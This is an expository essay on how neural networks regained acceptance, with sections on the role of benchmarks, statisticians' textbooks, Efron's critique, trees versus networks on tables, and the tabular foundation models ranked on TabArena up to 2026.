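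Companies hired many of the leading researchers. Google recruited Andrew Ng and later Hinton for its Google Brain laboratory, Facebook recruited LeCun in 2013 to start its AI laboratory, and Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014. The 2012 ImageNet victory accelerated the hiring, but the hiring had begun by the time Google founded Google Brain in 2011. Speech results were already good then, and nobody had yet entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest.

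Matthew Zeiler, a winner of the 2013 contest, thought ImageNet had triggered the change in opinion. He recalled very promising speech results shortly before, but said they "didn't take off publicly" in the same way. A correctly labelled photograph is easier to appreciate than a lower word error rate, and in 2012 far more university researchers could enter a public image contest than could build a commercial speech recogniser.

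### Did the evidence change, or the standard of evidence?

Neural networks' higher benchmark scores only partly explain why researchers adopted the networks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) defines a benchmark as a prediction problem, a standard dataset divided for training and testing, a measure of success, and a public ranking. The choice of any of these can affect which method wins.

The sociologists of science Koch and Peterson trace the practice to the American defence research agency DARPA, where in 1985 the programme manager Allen Sears proposed funding speech research through contests on unseen recordings. The first, in 1987, was between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. The hidden Markov model, a method linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won narrowly, and a year later it won easily. The kind of recogniser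 that deep networks improved on in 2009 had therefore won acceptance in much the same way as deep networks later did.

In Koch and Peterson's account, such contests gradually made accuracy more important than everything else. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so favors methods that learn from little data. Tables of final accuracy largely replaced these curves. Once only accuracy counted, deep learning was bound to do well because it gained the most from more data and faster chips, even though it was hard to explain and needed a lot of computation.

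They go further and argue that deep learning took over because of data and computing, not because of any major intellectual advance. They call AlexNet nearly identical in architecture to LeCun's network of 1989. The two networks are similar, but the experiments by AlexNet's creators don't support so strong a claim. AlexNet's creators wrote that without random patches, overfitting would have forced them to use much smaller networks, and that without rectifiers they could not have experimented with such large ones. A larger copy of the 1989 network would probably have trained slowly and overfitted.

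Koch and Peterson's figures show that publication on rival methods stayed roughly level while the field grew, so those methods' share fell. Koch and Peterson write that the methods "effectively faded away after 2013", but they also note that millions of people still use them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats the claim, saying that boosting, SVMs and other approaches faded rapidly, without explaining that the decline was in their share of publications.

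In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), the philosopher Ravit Dotan and the computer scientist Smitha Milli ask why one contest changed the field when the four that Schmidhuber's group had won did not. They argue that a victory can't justify such a change unless people already agree that the contest measures what matters.

Suppose that one method has an error rate of 40% with a thousand training images and 26% with a million, while another has 70% and 16%. Which is better depends on the number of images, so someone who prefers the second has decided that the case with a million matters more. PASCAL had 20 classes and 19,737 images in 2010, while ImageNet had 1,000 classes and about 1.46 million images. Dotan and Milli conclude that the 2012 result showed that deep learning worked and also led people to judge all methods under the conditions that suited it best, with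 plenty of data and computing power.

They think this choice has political and environmental consequences. Entries earned no credit in the contest for using less electricity or less data about people, and expensive training favours large companies. By one estimate they cite, the computing power used to train the most prominent systems doubled about every three and a half months from 2012 on, instead of every two years.

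Their argument describes the years after 2012 better than it describes the contest itself. The organisers had chosen a huge dataset and an accuracy score before any deep network entered, and the specialists who lost had accepted both, so by the existing standard, the evidence had changed. Networks also did not always need more data than their rivals. On Switchboard, a network trained on 309 hours of speech matched a Gaussian system trained on 2,000 hours. But 309 hours is over 100 million slices of audio, which is still a large dataset by the standards of a medical study.

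Afterwards, people became willing to infer more from a high score. In 2017 the machine-learning researchers Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht used an award speech at the NIPS conference to compare deep learning to "alchemy". They recalled that the conference's reviewers had once insisted on rigorous theory. LeCun replied that avoiding an effective method because nobody understands it yet is like looking for lost keys under a street light. Vapnik and Jackel had bet on much the same disagreement in 1995, but by 2017 most of the field sided with LeCun.

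Some of the new confidence rested on vision researchers' unchecked assumption that a better ImageNet model would also do better on other visual tasks. In 2019 Simon Kornblith and two colleagues at Google pointed out this assumption and tested it with 16 networks on 12 other image datasets. They found a strong correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the other datasets, so the assumption was mostly right for photographs. None of those datasets contained the tables of mixed data, such as ages, incomes and blood pressures, that many applied statisticians work with.

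## How far statisticians changed their minds

We can roughly date the return of neural networks from statistics textbooks. *An Introduction to Statistical Learning* (James, Witten and colleagues, 2013) taught a wide audience regression, the lasso, decision trees, boosting and SVMs, but had no chapter on neural networks. Its short history of the field, which ran from least squares to decision trees and additive models, didn't mention them either.

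Two of the four authors, Hastie and Tibshirani, had already written a chapter on neural networks for *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, so they hadn't overlooked the method. They said they had concentrated on the methods they thought most widely applicable. They probably wrote most of the later book before the ImageNet result of late 2012, at a time when leaving out neural networks would have surprised few statisticians.

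Three years later, Efron and Hastie's *Computer Age Statistical Inference* included a 24-page chapter called "Neural Networks and Deep Learning", after one on random forests and boosting and before one on SVMs. When James, Witten and colleagues (2021) revised the introductory book, they added a 58-page chapter on deep learning, longer than the chapters on trees (40 pages) and SVMs (36).

Hastie co-wrote all of these books, and he and his co-authors are unusually interested in computing, so the dates may be early for the profession as a whole. In 2025 a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, *Generalized linear neural network models*, was still explaining to statisticians how to replace the linear part of a familiar regression model with a network. One reader understood how to get the usual measures of uncertainty for each weight but was unsure how to interpret the weights themselves.

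### Baseball salaries

The 2021 book asks whether analysts should now discard their older tools. To answer, James and his co-authors predicted the 1987 salaries of 263 baseball players from 19 measurements, mostly of their performance. They fitted three models to 176 of the players and tested them on the other 87:

| Model | Parameters | Average error (thousands of dollars) | Share of variance explained |
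|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 20 | 254.7 | 0.56 |
| Lasso | 12 | 252.3 | 0.51 |
| Network, 64 hidden units | 1,409 | 257.4 | 0.54 |

(With 19 inputs, the network should have 64 × 20 + 65 = 1,345 weights, which is the number in *When to Use Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides on the same example.)

If the standard deviation of the players' individual errors is about as large as their average, each average has a standard error of about 27, so the three models are tied. The network had about eight weights per training player and still did not overfit badly, which would have surprised many people in 1990. But James and colleagues "spent a fair bit of time fiddling" with its settings, whereas the linear models took almost no effort. They also stopped training at 1,000 passes, and mention that the test error began to rise slowly after that. If they used the test players to choose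 that point, the network's reported error is slightly too low.

A regression using only four of the measurements then had the lowest average error, 224.8. It also gives a table of coefficients that a baseball fan can understand and dispute. For example, one more hit in 1986 is associated with about $3,060 more in salary (standard error $1,020) if the other three measurements stay the same.

Two other examples in the chapter gave similar results. A recurrent network with 205 weights explained 42% of the variance in the next day's trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange, and a linear model with 16 coefficients explained 41%. A lasso model that only recorded which words occurred in a film review classified reviews as favourable or unfavourable with 88% accuracy. A simple recurrent network, which read the words in order, was 76% accurate, and a more elaborate one was 87% accurate.

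The comparison on film reviews is weaker evidence for simple models than it looks. By early 2020 the best networks scored above 95% on the same reviews, so the linear model had tied only with what the book calls an "entry level" network. A reader who spent an ordinary amount of time on the network would probably have got the same tie.

James and colleagues advise trying simple models as well as deep learning, which they expect to be attractive when the training set is extremely large and interpreting the model matters little. They add in their lecture slides, *Deep Learning*, that its big successes often come on problems with little noise, such as recognising images. Friedman had drawn a similar distinction between recognising a chair and predicting what will happen to a patient.

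### Efron's reconsideration

In 2001 Bradley Efron doubted Breiman's case for black boxes. By 2020 he had partly changed his mind, writing that "Breiman turned out to be more prescient than me". He called prediction algorithms a powerful addition to statistics, but thought they needed substantial further development before scientists could use them routinely.

His main example was a study of 102 men, 52 of them with prostate cancer, and the activity of 6,033 genes in each. He used half the men for training and half for testing, first dividing them at random. Then he trained on the men with the lowest identification numbers and tested on those with the highest:

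| Method | Errors on 51 men, random division | Errors on 51 men, low numbers against high |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1 | 12 |
| Boosted trees | 2 | 14 |
| Neural network | 7 or 8 | not reported |
| Support vector machine | 11 | not reported |
| Lasso | 13 | not reported |

The network, with 780,736 parameters for 51 training cases, performed much worse than the trees. But the results in the second column worried Efron more. He suspected that the researchers had enrolled the men in numerical order and that small details of the laboratory work had changed over time. A random division hides any such change because it puts men enrolled early and late in both halves. A doctor who used the forest on next year's patients might get closer to 12 errors than to one.

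Efron conjectured that algorithms that combine many weak predictors are more vulnerable to such changes than a regression with a few strong ones. He had some evidence from his logistic regression for sick babies, which had an error rate of 20% in its first year and 22% on the next year's babies. But the prostate data were different, and he did not report how the lasso did on the late prostate patients, so we can't conclude from the comparison that traditional methods would have lost less accuracy.

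He also gave a reason why scientists may learn less from good predictions than it seems. Suppose an analyst has 25 measurements with a variance of 1 and wants to know their true mean. The sample mean has an expected squared error of 1/25 = 0.04, and the sample median about 0.063, or 57% more. If the task is instead to predict the next measurement, that measurement's own variance of 1 adds to both errors, making them 1.04 and 1.063, so the median is only 2% worse. A poor estimate can therefore predict almost as well as a good one, because most of the prediction error comes from noise that no method can remove.

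Finding out which genes matter is harder still. In an idealised version of the gene study, if the number of irrelevant genes grows a hundredfold, accurate prediction requires about ten times as many relevant genes, but identifying them requires a hundred times as many. On the real data, Efron removed all 348 genes that the forest had used and fitted a second forest, which made no errors on the test men. He then removed the 364 genes that the second forest had used, and a third forest made one error. A list of the first forest's most important genes would therefore have been a poor guide to the causes of the disease.

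Efron summed up his view as "the emperor has nice clothes but they're not suitable for every occasion". His objections apply to tree ensembles at least as much as to networks. For example, he objected that a forest fitted to the effect of a cholesterol drug produced a jagged curve, although a tiny change in dose should hardly change the response. He expected networks to give smoother results.

### Too busy to try

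In about 1994, Andrew Gelman had the idea of trying Radford Neal's networks on survey data. Neal said he was too busy. Gelman didn't try it either, and he recalls in *Neural nets vs. regression models* that he must have been too busy as well.

Gelman wanted to predict people's answers from characteristics such as sex, ethnicity, age and state. His usual model was a multilevel regression, which pulls the estimate for a small group towards the estimates for similar groups. Neal's models used different mathematics but also gave similar people similar predictions. Gelman guessed that the two would do about equally well, because the choice of data matters more than the method of analysis. More recently he put the same question to a computer scientist, who said that his datasets were probably too small for the newer methods to be much use.

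Some of his readers had run the kind of test that he and Neal never did. One had compared networks, linear models and other methods on about 50 problems of predicting traits from gene activity. The methods all performed about the same, with a penalised linear regression slightly ahead. The reader argued that a curved relationship looks straight if the noise is larger than the curve, which leaves no extra pattern for a network to detect.

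### Why trees suited tables

Noise can explain why neural networks only tie with linear regression, but on many tables that mix different types of data, tree ensembles clearly beat both. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared trees and networks on such tables, using about 10,000 training rows for most of them and trying hundreds of settings for each method. The trees performed better and also ran faster. The researchers then altered the data to find out why the trees performed better.

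Part of the reason was that networks fit curves that are too smooth. If an outcome changes abruptly at age 65, a tree can capture the change with one split, but a sigmoid unit that goes from 0.05 to 0.95 within a year needs a weight of about 6 on age, and weight decay penalizes large weights. When the researchers smoothed the training outcomes, the trees got worse and the networks hardly changed, which suggests that the trees had been using irregular patterns that the networks missed. Efron wanted a drug's estimated effect to be smooth, but smoothness makes predictions worse when the outcome depends on a threshold.

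Useless columns also hurt networks more than trees, as they had when Nicholas Johnson reran the 2003 NIPS challenge. Grinsztajn and his colleagues linked this to rotation, which replaces a table's columns with mixtures of them. An ordinary network starts by forming weighted sums of its inputs, so it learns about equally well from age and income or from two mixtures of them. A tree does much worse on the mixtures because it splits on one column at a time. When the researchers rotated every table, the networks outperformed the trees. Columns in real tables usually have separate meanings, so splitting on one at a time gives trees an advantage.

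### Training before the data arrive

A method that reversed this result came from treating each dataset as one example among millions. In January 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues described it in *Nature* under the name TabPFN. They trained a large network in roughly this way:

- A program invents a random rule that links some columns to an outcome, and uses it to generate a table.
- The program hides the outcomes of some rows.
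- The network receives the whole table and predicts the hidden outcomes, and backpropagation adjusts its weights.
- The program repeats this with millions of different tables.

An analyst with data on 500 patients then gives the trained network all 500 rows, with their outcomes, and the row of a new patient. The network predicts the new patient's outcome without any change to its weights. People call such a model a tabular foundation model.

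TabPFN learns to approximate an average over many rules that could have produced a data table. This is related to Radford Neal's slow averaging over plausible weights, but TabPFN's makers do nearly all the computing in advance. Hollmann and colleagues reported that on classification problems it outperformed, in 2.8 seconds, a combination of the strongest rivals tuned for four hours. This version could handle only about 10,000 rows and 500 columns.

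Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) soon published a more independent test, *TabArena*, a benchmark they planned to keep updating. They kept only 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier studies, rejecting the rest as duplicate, artificial, too small, or otherwise unsuitable. Only 12 of the 47 datasets in the 2022 comparison by Grinsztajn and colleagues met their criteria, so the older evidence for trees was less solid than it had seemed.

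Erickson and colleagues ran 16 models and tuned most of them generously. For most methods, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, each with eight-fold cross-validation and up to an hour of computing. A single method could therefore take 200 hours on one split of a dataset. Boosted trees were still strong, but the best conventional networks equalled or beat them when the researchers averaged several tuned versions of each model. On the smaller datasets, the foundation models dominated without tuning. One of the researchers, Frank Hutter, is also at Prior Labs, the company that makes TabPFN, so the test was not fully independent.

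TabArena ranks methods by Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one method has a rating d points higher than another, its expected chance of doing better on a dataset is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and 400 points about 91%.

The ratings rose quickly in 2026. *TabPFN-3* (2026), whose first author is the same Léo Grinsztajn who had explained why trees win, reported in May that a slower version of the model led every rival outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 points, including tuned and averaged ones. By September, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), every method in the top ten was either a foundation model with its default settings or an automated system that combines many models. Both are reports by the model's makers. A November report on another model, *TabAbax* (2026), includes a ranking of 99 methods on all 51 datasets. These are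 some of its entries, all with default settings:

| Model | Elo rating | Average rank | Average gap to the best method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| EXAONE-Tabular | 1,742 | 14.1 | 9.7 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,626 | 20.8 | 11.7 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 1,577 | 24.2 | 13.0 |

The last column is the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset would reduce the model's error. An Elo rating reflects how often a model wins, but not by how much, so a model can climb the ranking through many narrow wins. The ratings of the top two models also have uncertainty margins of 65 to 161 points, so their order could easily be wrong.

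A separate ranking in *TabAbax* is less favourable to foundation models. Tuned and averaged boosted trees from the program CatBoost scored 1,169, almost the same as TabPFN-2.6's 1,174. The 51 datasets are also public, and developers have compared their models on them for more than a year, so some of the progress may come from adapting to those particular tables.

Still, by late 2026 networks were winning on the kind of data where trees had been the obvious choice. According to *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the benchmark's datasets have between 748 and 150,000 rows and come from ten fields, including finance and health care. The benchmark excludes survival analysis, training sets of fewer than 500 rows, and data in which the rows depend on one another or conditions change over time. It also divides the rows at random, so it does not test the danger in Efron's prostate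 example.

### Patients and sales

Medical statisticians had good reasons to change their minds slowly. In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 clinical studies that compared logistic regression with machine-learning methods, including networks, tree ensembles and SVMs. In the 145 comparisons they judged to have a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. In the other 137, the machine-learning methods did better, by enough to raise an AUC from 0.80 to about 0.85. The advantage therefore appeared only in the less trustworthy comparisons, much as Schwarzer and his colleagues had found with cancer studies in 2000.

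The median study in the review had 1,250 patients, but more data did not always help networks. A reader of Gelman's blog pointed to a 2018 study in which Google researchers used the electronic records of more than 200,000 hospital patients to predict what would happen to them. The networks improved on logistic regression by at most 0.01 or 0.02 in AUC. The reader complained that the researchers had reported the logistic regression results only in a supplement.

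All this evidence predates the tabular foundation models, which may do better on clinical data. Their high rankings on TabArena don't prove that they do, because medical researchers often need to predict survival times or apply a model in a different hospital.

The change has been clearer in forecasting since Chatfield asked in 1993 whether networks were a passing fad. The researchers who could not replicate a network result in 2017 then tested machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series and found that standard statistical methods were more accurate at every forecasting distance. Their leader, Spyros Makridakis, also ran the M4 competition that the hybrid network won in 2018.

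In its successor, M5, held in 2020, entrants forecast Walmart's daily sales. The winner and most of the other leading entrants used boosted trees, and the third-placed entry averaged the forecasts of 43 neural networks. But only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat the organisers' best standard method, a form of exponential smoothing.

In 2024 Amazon researchers released Chronos, a forecasting network pretrained on a large collection of time series. It can forecast a new series without further training. On datasets it had not been trained on, it was about as accurate as methods fitted to those datasets, and sometimes more accurate. This is useful for short series, such as the sales of a shop with little history, where the networks of the 1990s did badly.

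### A few hundred or a few thousand rows in 2026

Slowness is no longer a serious objection to using neural networks on small tables, because an analyst no longer has to wait days to find out that a model is bad. Training the baseball network took 1,000 passes through the data on 176 players, or about 740 million multiplications. That would have taken about 36 minutes on LeCun's 1989 workstation, and would take about a second on a laptop of the early 2020s. Foundation models need more computing for each prediction because they process the whole training table, and Erickson and colleagues recommend a graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory.

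Tuning remains a fair complaint against a network that an analyst trains from scratch. James and his co-authors had to experiment with the settings just to tie with linear regression, and the best conventional networks on TabArena achieved their results by trying 200 settings. A foundation model mostly removes this work because it performs well with its default settings. It is the first kind of neural network that could reasonably count as an off-the-shelf method for tabular data, as the 2009 textbook defines the term.

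Overfitting is less of a danger than one might expect from the number of weights. A foundation model does not adjust its weights to the analyst's data, so it can't memorise the noise in the data as an ordinary network can. It can still be wrong if the real data differ from the tables used in its training. Small samples also make any improvement hard to confirm. With 300 patients and an error rate of 20%, the standard error of that rate is about 2.3 percentage points, so an analyst may be unable to tell whether the network is better than logistic regression on that problem. In that case, the 2021 textbook's advice to use the simpler model is still sensible.

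The complaint about opacity has hardly weakened. TabPFN can give a range of likely values for a new case, and an analyst can shuffle a column to see whether the predictions get worse, but neither method estimates the effect of a measurement with a standard error. In one respect the newer models are harder to interpret than the old ones, because a foundation model such as TabPFN uses the same weights for every dataset. Inspecting those weights can't reveal anything about a particular group of patients, whereas the weights of a 1990s network were fitted to the analyst's own data.
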